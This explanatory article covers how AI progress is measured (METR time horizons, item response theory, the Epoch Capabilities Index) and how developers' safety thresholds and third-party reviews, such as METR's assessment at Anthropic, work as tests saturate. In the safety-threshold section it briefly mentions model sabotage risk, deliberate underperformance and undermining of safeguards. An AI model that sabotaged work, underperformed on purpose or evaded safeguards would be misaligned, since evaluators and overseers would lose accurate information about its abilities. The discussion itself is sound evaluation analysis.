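November's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is faster than the 131 days January's revision gave for the period since 2023, but slower than the 89 days it gave for the period since 2024. We therefore can't tell from it whether progress accelerated during 2026. That would require fitting trends with the same starting date to both suites.

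Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as an addition to the original suite. Shared tasks can link two suites, but only over the range of difficulty they cover. The original suite has no tasks that take humans more than about 30 hours, so measurements beyond that point depend entirely on whether the human times for the new tasks are right.

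A rough calculation shows how much these times matter. In March 2025 METR put the best model's horizon at about one hour. A rise to 27 hours over the next 20 months is 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. If people could do the new tasks in half the time METR assumes, the horizon would be 13.5 hours and the doubling time 5.3 months. METR's figure of 3.6 months comes from a fitted trend, which depends on more than its two endpoints, so it needn't match either result.

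The 27-hour horizon is also well below what Cotra, a METR employee, expected. In March she guessed that horizons on the suite's kind of software task would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, and that her colleagues might struggle to write tasks that could measure them. Either models improved less than she thought or the new tasks are harder for models than old tasks of similar length would have been, but the published horizons aren't enough to tell which.

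METR also tested models on tasks that can't be scored automatically. It had models design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did see some progress in designing evaluations, rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". But these ratings don't include how long the tasks take people, so they can't be used in the logistic fit. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

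AI may well progress faster on work where a program can check the answer, because developers can more easily train models on it by trial and error. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. Evidence on how much AI speeds up research as a whole has to come from other sources, such as the internal company data behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

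### Which errors affect the growth rate

Many criticisms of the time horizon concern its level, but a wrong level doesn't necessarily mean a wrong growth rate. If every human time in the suite were twice the true value, every model's horizon would double. The ratio between any two models' horizons, and therefore the doubling time, would stay the same.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by reanalysing METR's data. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Kwa had explained that METR leaves out failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. He also says he has no idea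 whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5, but he considers the slope of the long-run trend the important result and stands by it.

An error that grows with task length changes the slope. This could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest people, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with a related worry. Most long tasks have only estimated times, so a consistent error in those estimates could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025. Only recent models can do such tasks, so this error would affect the recent trend much more than the trend since 2019.

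Small samples are another concern. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) objects that some estimates depended on as few as 14 samples in the range that mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks of one to two hours but none of two to four hours, and the logistic fit put its horizon at 59 minutes. Kwa accepts that the number of tasks, though adequate at first, had become a problem. The January revision narrowed the uncertainty somewhat, lowering the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

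### Whether every doubling is the same size

Showing that AI progress is speeding up requires a scale on which each step stands for the same amount of improvement, just as each degree on a thermometer stands for the same change in temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has this property.

Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for the models, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

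The flat stretch may also help explain why GPT-4's estimates fell so much in January. Both versions had horizons of a few minutes, where a slight change in measured ability changes the horizon a lot. If so, comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 would be a particularly unstable way to measure the speed of progress.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute METR's finding that horizons have grown exponentially. When they rescaled and plotted their own estimates of model ability, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. They suggest that METR may have been measuring general ability on its tasks, even where its conversion into human time was off. But they see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep increasing with task length at the same rate beyond the current tasks. If difficulty increases only slightly among tasks that take several days, horizons would rise quickly with little real improvement,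 while a steep increase would make progress seem to stall.

The shape of the growth curve is also disputed. Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the data fit several curves that diverge widely in the future. METR answers that an exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That supports the exponential as a description of past progress, but not necessarily as a forecast. Kwa himself calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because most projects of that length involve working with other people, which METR's tasks don't.

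### Benchmark tasks and real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes how people use the chart. Many who share it imply that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR rejects that reading. Its tasks suit a newcomer with no background knowledge, and models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic checks score it. A 50% success rate is also too low for many jobs, and Kwa says some tasks are worth automating only above 98%.

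Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the chart with records of how OpenAI and Google use their own models. Extrapolating from METR's data, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time would be 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes.

Naam reconstructed the 26.7-hour figure from scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, but METR's own results suggest a smaller gap. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is for 50% success. The 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon at METR's average slope and about a tenth for Claude Opus 4.6. Those ratios would put the 80% horizon at three to five hours now, which is still at least 13 times OpenAI's figure.

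Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR-based forecasts predicted. This casts more doubt on the chart as a measure of speed, although it covers only four months at one company. The tasks in such records also change. Employees may hand over harder work as models improve, which can keep the success rate flat.

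## Can old and new tests be put on one scale?

METR has to time people on its tasks, which becomes very expensive as the tasks get longer. Evaluators can avoid that cost by using existing scores. If some models have taken both an old test and a new one, their results show how much harder the new test is, and evaluators can then use a formula to put all the tests and models on one scale. Epoch AI maintains such an index. Its broad ordering of models is fairly dependable, but the distances between models, which are needed to estimate how fast models are improving, depend partly on assumptions that can't be tested with the scores.

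### How item response theory works

Exam boards have long needed to compare students who sat different exams. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates each student's ability and the difficulty of each question (or "item") together. A student who correctly answers questions that most good students miss gets a high ability estimate, and a question that even good students miss gets a high difficulty estimate. Each estimate depends on the other, but with enough students and questions, the results narrow down both.

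Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the idea to AI and treat each benchmark as a single item. Their formula is

score(m, b) = σ( α_b (C_m − D_b) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

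The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, ARC-AGI and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine learning tasks). A model has to gain about 35 points on Epoch's index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 points to do so on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope. ARC-AGI therefore separates models better when their capability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML remains informative over a wider range of capability.

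Only the difference between capability and difficulty enters the formula, so the scores alone can't determine the scale. The predicted scores would stay the same if 5 were added to every capability and difficulty, or if all the capabilities and difficulties were doubled and all the slopes halved. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande (a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning), to 0 and its slope to 1, which gives the scale a zero point and a unit. When they used other benchmarks instead, the estimates changed very little.

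### Linking two tests, step by step

Suppose an old test and a new test both have a slope of 2, and the old test has a difficulty of 0. Solving the formula for the difference between capability and difficulty gives

C − D = ln( s / (1 − s) ) / α,

where s is the score as a fraction.

Model X scores 88% on the old test, so the formula gives it a capability of ln(0.88 / 0.12) / 2, or about 1. X scores 12% on the new test, which puts it about 1 unit below that test's difficulty. The new test therefore has a difficulty of about 2.

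Model Y has taken only the new test and scores 50%, so its capability equals the test's difficulty, about 2. Y is a full unit ahead of X, although their expected scores on the old test, 98% for Y and 88% for X, differ by only 10 points. The new test makes this large difference in capability visible, and the difference can be placed on the old scale because X took both tests.

Suppose X had scored 16% on the new test instead of 12%. X would then be only 0.83 units below the test's difficulty, so the estimated difficulty would be 1.83 instead of 2. Y's estimated capability would also fall to 1.83, and its lead over X would shrink by a sixth, even though Y's score hasn't changed. A four-point error is quite ordinary on a 100-question test, where a 12% score has a standard error of 3.2 points. Running Y on the old test would hardly help catch the error, because Y's expected score there would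 be 97.5% instead of 98.2%.

The result of chain-linking the Artificial Analysis index also depended on which model served as the link. Ho and colleagues reduce this problem by using every model scored on more than one test, so that random errors in individual scores partly cancel. This doesn't remove errors that affect all the linking models in the same way, such as a harness that lowers all their scores on the new test.

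### What Ho and colleagues found

Their data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 that testing every model on every benchmark would have produced. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models provide few links between benchmarks. After fixing WinoGrande's difficulty and slope, they had 253 capabilities, difficulties and slopes to estimate, with about five scores for each.

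Some scores came from Epoch AI's own runs, which use consistent setups. Others came from outside sources that often used different harnesses for different models. When a model had several results on a benchmark, the researchers used the highest.

The researchers found that the capability of the best models had risen by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the distance from GPT-4.5 (2.09) to GPT-5 at its "high" reasoning setting (2.65). The estimate didn't depend much on particular benchmarks. When they dropped some at random and repeated the calculation 100 times, the median was 0.54, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

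The choice of period mattered more. The main analysis starts in 2023, and adding the sparse earlier data lowered the rate to 0.42 units a year.

Ho and colleagues also compared their scale with METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models METR had measured, and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, so capability accounted for about 85% of the variation in log time horizons. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62.

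The fitted line also converts one growth rate into the other. A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6, so the horizon doubles every 4.1 months. The paper's main text gives about five months, but its formula gives four. The 4.1-month figure is close to the 131 days (4.3 months) that METR estimated in January 2026 for the period since 2023. The agreement is encouraging because METR's tasks and Epoch's benchmarks are mostly different. But any two measures that rise steadily as models improve will correlate strongly across several years of models, even if both are distorted.

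Ho and colleagues also used this framework for a rough check on whether developers' tuning for well-known tests inflates the scale. They compared benchmarks that at least one large developer had reported with benchmarks that none had. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, equal to two or three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the result isn't statistically significant. The comparison used only 19 benchmarks, all from 2024 or later, and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

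### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI turned this method into a continuously updated index that combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the original paper and some DeepMind researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch owns the index and publishes the code.

The index keeps the same formula but anchors its scale to two models instead of one benchmark. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This 20-point gap corresponds to a rise from 7% to 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, a competition mathematics test, and from 1% to 25% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test.

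Epoch now estimates the values with Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each model and benchmark instead of a single best fit. Epoch publishes the average with a 90% interval around it. It also estimates a noise level for each benchmark, so erratic tests count for less. To enter the index, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after all benchmarks are adjusted to the same range. Scores outside these limits are weak evidence of how capable a model is.

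Epoch recalculates everything together whenever new results arrive. The formula gives harder tests a higher difficulty, so adding them doesn't cause a sudden drop like the one in the Artificial Analysis index in January 2026. But the index values of old models can change even if nobody has tested them again. The table compares an early version of Epoch AI's index, covering 147 models and 39 benchmarks, with a later Epoch AI table that includes models released up to August 2026.

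| Model | Early value | Later value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | 137.6 | +1.1 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.6 | +5.7 |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 146.9 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 145.8 | −0.4 |

Four of the five values moved by about a point or less. Kimi K2's value rose by almost six points, which put it above GPT-4.5. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year, so this revision equals about five months of progress. New scores, new benchmarks and the change in statistical method may all have contributed to it.

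The gap between similar models can be more stable than their scores. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 161 points, one ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch's later table lists them at 162.5 and 161.7, so both scores rose by more than a point while the gap stayed at about one point. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is too wide to show which model is better. Anyone using the index to study progress should take all scores from the same version and save a copy.

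Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* called the index "saturation-proof". That is true of the scale, which has no maximum, but the index still needs unsaturated tests because a model that scored above 90% on every available benchmark wouldn't qualify for an ECI score.

Some new tests can't enter the index either. Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks that use Elo ratings, because the formula only works with scores between 0 and 1. The same rule would exclude AA-Briefcase's head-to-head ranking of office work, so part of the field's shift towards realistic tasks is hard to capture in the index.

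### Where the links are weakest

The method can place a new test only if some model has taken both it and a test already on the scale. The shared models don't have to be old. GPT-4 could link a 2021 test to a 2023 test, and GPT-5 could link the 2023 test to one from 2025. But each link adds some error. If a comparison passed through four links, each with a typical error of 0.17 units as in the example, the combined error would typically be about 0.34 units, or about seven months of progress at 0.55 units a year. Epoch's real data have many parallel links, which should reduce the error, but developers weaken the links when they stop reporting results on older tests.

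The newest tests have the least certain positions on the scale. Models usually score close to zero on them at first, where the S-curve is almost flat. With a slope of 2, raising a model's score from 2% to 3% lowers the test's estimated difficulty by 0.21 units, while raising it from 50% to 51% lowers the estimate by only 0.02. On a 100-question test, one more or one fewer correct answer can therefore shift the estimate about ten times as much when the test is new as when scores are in the middle of its range.

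For this reason, Ho and colleagues think their formula probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. The first model to do well on such a benchmark may then get too high a value until other models' results correct the estimate of its difficulty. This makes recent progress harder to measure, since the best models' values depend most on the newest benchmarks.

The curve is also flat at the top, where saturated tests lie, and a ceiling below 100% can add another error there. If mistakes in the answer key limit scores to 95%, a formula that assumes a maximum of 100% will make a model that answers every question correctly appear slightly limited. Lewis notes that Epoch can adjust the curve for such ceilings, as it does for guessing on multiple-choice tests, but the ceilings of most benchmarks are unknown.

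Treating each benchmark as one item also means that splitting a benchmark gives it more weight. If someone entered MMLU as two separate halves, it would count about twice as much without any new evidence. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and would prefer to use answers to individual questions, but they used overall scores because question-level results don't exist for many benchmarks.

### One ability or several?

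The formula gives each model a single capability score, so it can't represent a model that is strong in one field and weak in another. Ho and colleagues found, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes identifying countries from images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

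The alternative is to give each model several abilities. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, write the chance that model m answers question x correctly as

p = σ( α_x (Θ_m · K_x − δ_x) ).

Θ_m is now a list of abilities, and K_x is a list of weights (called "loadings") that set how much each ability counts for the question. The model's ability for that question is the sum of its abilities, each multiplied by its weight. As before, δ_x is the difficulty and α_x is the slope.

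Suppose model A has 2 units of coding ability and 1 of vision, and model B has 1 of coding and 2 of vision. A coding question that weights coding at 0.9 and vision at 0.1 gives A an ability of 1.9 and B an ability of 1.1. If the question's difficulty is 1.5 and its slope is 2, A should answer correctly 69% of the time and B 31%. A scale that averaged the two abilities into one would put both models at 1.5 and predict 50% for each.

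Krumdick and colleagues tested whether the additional abilities improve predictions. They ran all 65 models on the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They then took models that were not used to fit the formula and predicted their scores on 112 other tasks from a few answers. With several abilities in the formula, 16 well-chosen questions were enough to bring the average error below 7 percentage points. This version generally predicted better than the one-ability version, but the two were about equal when the researchers used very few questions and chose them all in advance. The main experiment left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so it covers few of today's leading systems.

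Their best formula still includes a general ability that counts for every question, alongside three narrower ones. This partly supports both sides, since models have distinct strengths but much of their performance varies together.

Epoch AI defends its single number with similar evidence, from comparing how pairs of benchmarks rank the models they share. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If coding and mathematics were largely separate abilities, the correlation between different categories should have been much lower.

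Epoch points out two weaknesses in this evidence. First, some pairs of benchmarks share as few as five models. With only five models, two unrelated tests would still show a rank correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. A median over many pairs is less likely to be high by chance, but the individual figures mean little. Second, benchmarks that cover many years of releases tend to agree because almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. A buyer comparing this month's leading models will probably find less agreement than 0.73 suggests.

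A single number is easier to defend for a trend over many years, because researchers want to measure the common improvement. It also needs less data. Fitting three abilities to Ho and colleagues' 179 models and 38 benchmarks would require estimating almost 700 values from 1,324 scores, fewer than two scores per value. Many different sets of abilities would then fit about equally well, and the analyst would need extra assumptions to choose between them. Measuring several abilities also produces several trends, so anyone who wants one overall speed must still decide how much each ability counts.

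As a compromise, Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside its general index. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160. The mathematics and software indices use subsets of the general index's benchmarks, while the cybersecurity index adds many of its own. Epoch warns that highly specialized models can score low on the general index despite being very capable in their field.

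### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Epoch describes its index as linear and says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that capability has no natural unit and that the size of each step depends on the curve Epoch chose.

If successive models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the S-curve puts each model one unit above the last, so progress is steady. Measured on a straight line from 0 to 100%, the same models gain 23, 15 and 7 points, so progress is slowing. The data don't show which curve is right, because a straight line that stops at 0 and 100% fitted Ho and colleagues' scores about as well as the S-curve did (an R² of 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the S-curve).

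Lewis considers this problem fairly minor for the overall picture. The index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, so changing the curve would alter individual gaps more than the broad pattern. The problem is more serious when comparing the sizes of gaps. In the analysis that included older data, Ho and colleagues found a gain of about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 1 unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive. They suggest that people noticed the later step less because many models came out in between, or that the sparse data on older models distorted the formula's results. Lewis argues that there was never a good reason to expect the units to match people's impressions.

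Educational testing has the same difficulty. Researchers link exams for different school years to follow children's progress. Depending on the method they use, the gaps between pupils can appear to widen or narrow with age, and they have little basis for deciding which result is correct. This happens even though their data, with hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, is much better than Epoch's, which covers a few dozen benchmarks and about 200 models.

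Another problem is that benchmark makers design tests to separate the models of their day. If models began to improve more slowly, and new benchmarks spread smaller differences over a wider range of scores, scores could keep rising at the usual pace. In principle, fitting the formula would reveal this, because the new benchmarks would get steeper slopes and the models smaller gains. But that works only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and slope, which Lewis thinks is doubtful.

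The choice of subjects tested can also distort the trend. If a new training method raises reasoning ability by 2 units and changes nothing else, an index with a quarter of its weight on reasoning tests rises by about 0.5 units. If test makers have produced so many reasoning tests that these carry three quarters of the weight, the index rises by about 1.5 units.

Lewis suspects that something like this contributed to the apparent acceleration of 2024. In Ho and colleagues' data, the growth rate nearly doubled that spring, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Epoch now reports that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In the same period, researchers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models well. Lewis found that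 benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, which is consistent with the index having shifted towards the new models' strengths.

Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may be better at separating models, in which case the formula has handled them correctly. Older tests may also have flatter estimated slopes because most models in the data are recent and score near the top on those tests. The statistical evidence for a sudden change is weak as well. When Ho and colleagues applied their detection method to simulated data without any acceleration, it still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

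Epoch has looked for the acceleration in other measures. According to Lewis, Epoch found it in METR's time horizons and in a set of mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML. Lewis argues that METR's suite also combines short, simple tasks with longer ones that demand more reasoning, so it could share the distortion. WeirdML is a single test, so it is less vulnerable to a changing mix of benchmarks, but it is also a narrow basis for judging AI as a whole.

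One reader answered Lewis that temperature has no obvious unit either. Different kinds of thermometer can disagree except at the points where their makers calibrated them to match, yet scientists built useful scales by checking which measurements predicted the outcomes they needed. Lewis accepts the comparison but replies that thermometers disagreed only slightly, whereas measures of AI progress follow trends with different basic shapes. Epoch's index rises in a roughly straight line, while time horizons grow exponentially. When Epoch launched the index, its rule of thumb was that 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon.

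Krumdick and colleagues judge a scale by how well it predicts scores on tests that a model hasn't taken. A scale can predict these scores well without having a natural unit, and anyone can check the predictions by running the model on those tests. But accurate predictions wouldn't show whether progress doubled in speed in 2024, because a scale with differently spaced units could make exactly the same predictions.

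## What happens to safety thresholds when the tests behind them saturate?

AI developers also use tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Once models saturate such a test, developers can no longer use it to rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score doesn't prove that a model has the ability either. Anthropic ran into this problem with its tests of AI research and came to rely on staff surveys and estimates of how fast its models were improving. In November 2026 it announced that it had crossed its safety threshold for AI research. Most of the best evidence on whether it had crossed the threshold is confidential.

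### How a threshold triggers safeguards

In a safety framework, a developer lists capabilities that could cause severe harm, sets a threshold for each, and describes the safeguards it will use once a model crosses it. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have a similar structure.

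Developers usually publish the test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. The thresholds describe real-world abilities, which the tests measure only indirectly. Nobody can safely test whether a model would help a stranger build a weapon, so evaluators ask it questions about laboratory work or watch volunteers attempt harmless versions of that work with its help.

### What a high score leaves open

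Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model could seriously help someone make a weapon, and they give it a written test on laboratory methods. A dangerous model would pass 98% of the time, but a harmless one would still pass 40% of the time, because answering questions is easier than guiding a beginner through the work. Failing the test would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to 0.8%, while passing would raise it to only 38%.

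Now suppose models improve until even harmless ones pass 95% of the time. A pass then barely changes the evaluators' estimate, raising it from 20% to 20.5%. They can look for better evidence or add the safeguards without it.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its "ASL-3" protections, the safeguards for the weapons threshold, to Claude Opus 4. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not established that it had. OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision about biological risk for its ChatGPT agent that July.

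Low scores can also mislead if evaluators don't draw out the model's best performance. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests in the previous year had left out basic techniques, such as giving a model several attempts and keeping the best one. The company thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

### From research tests to staff surveys

Evaluators could still use newer hacking tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Harder tests of AI research are more difficult to make, because a realistic project can take people weeks and often has no answer that a program can check.

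An Anthropic system card described all the company's tests of AI research as close to saturation, as a commentator quoted by the LessWrong user wunan noted. Heavy users of the model estimated in the card that it had sped them up by a median factor of two and a mean factor above three, so a few people must have given very high figures. The commentator suspected that the answers were inflated but thought the card offered very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration of AI research. Another user didn't believe the figures at all, citing METR's finding that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

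In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research, which was the threshold then in force. It conceded that ruling out this ability had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, much like the report its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

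METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

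METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. The lack of such reports comes too late to inform a release decision. METR asked Anthropic for earlier signs of progress and a better survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists some signs that Anthropic had already shared privately, including results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for faster research.

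### What OpenAI stopped tracking

Developers can also change which capabilities they track. OpenAI began with four categories in 2023: hacking, persuasion, model autonomy, and a combined category for chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Version 2, from April 2025, has three tracked categories and a new group of "Research Categories". OpenAI says these areas could cause severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking, and that it is still developing threat models and tests for them.

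| Capability | First framework, 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical threats | tracked | tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | tracked | research category |
| Hacking | tracked | tracked |
| Persuasion | tracked | outside the framework |
| Long-range autonomy and self-replication | tracked under model autonomy | research categories |
| AI self-improvement | tracked under model autonomy | tracked separately |
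| Deliberate underperformance, undermining safeguards | no separate category | research categories |

OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that the company's recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model above "medium", according to Fortune (2025), so a rating one level higher could have blocked a release. OpenAI dropped the category before a model exceeded that limit, but the timing doesn't prove that it did so to avoid blocking a release.

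Experts disagreed about the update. Fortune reported that several praised OpenAI on social media for the clearer risk categories and the greater emphasis on self-replication and evasion of safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had downgraded key risks and warned that the framework's list of changes was incomplete.

### How Anthropic redefined its thresholds

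Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since September 2023. The table shows the main changes to the thresholds and to how Anthropic applies them, along with the reasons the company gives in the policy's changelog and introduction and on its policy page.

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Self-replication prompts more testing instead of automatically triggering safeguards | The ability, at the level first considered, didn't require them |
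| 2.0 | New threshold for AI research | Rapid advances could outpace safety work |
| 2.0 | A reasoned case that a model is far from a threshold replaces tests fixed in advance | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too strict, and the best tests change often |
| 2.1, March 2025 | AI research threshold split into entry-level automation and dramatic acceleration | To clarify which abilities need which safeguards |
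| 3.0, February 2026 | Company plans separated from recommendations for the whole industry | A pause by one developer could leave the world less safe |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "Doubling" refers to AI progress, not researchers' productivity | The earlier wording was ambiguous |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat more closely |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Progress must actually speed up for the AI research threshold to apply | Steady progress may simply continue at the same rate |

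Under version 3.4, Anthropic can cross the AI research threshold in two ways. The first is for its models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The second also requires that it be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling and that progress will accelerate further.

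Anthropic illustrates "double" with a hypothetical normal year in which computing power grows threefold and better algorithms make it three times as effective, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so a company progressing at double speed achieves an 81-fold gain in one year.

The July change concerns a case in which AI makes up for a slowdown. If progress would have fallen from 10 index points a year to 5 without AI, but AI keeps it at 10, AI has doubled what the rate would have been. Progress is no faster than before, so Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

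### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic tested how well an outsider could judge such a threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

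Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could have seen a single jump when the Mythos models appeared and otherwise steady progress. The scores of unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. METR also dated each model by when it became available to most employees, which put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

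METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses, including some that make different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the speedup was 1.4.

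The measurement doesn't show whether progress has doubled, because both ranges include values well above and below 2. The choice of baseline adds to the uncertainty. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress, but Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow, which may make the later increase look larger than it is. METR also considered whether Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or whether its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

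Most of the METR team nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a true speedup near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR said the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

| Question | METR's published answer | What Anthropic withheld |
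|---|---|---|
| How fast are models improving? | About twice as fast as before | Most of the supporting evidence apart from AECI |
| How much of the acceleration comes from AI? | A majority, perhaps 80% | METR's reasons for attributing it to AI |
| Is anything likely to prevent further acceleration? | No clear bottleneck | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic's models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration. It was much less certain about the 80% figure, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's share.

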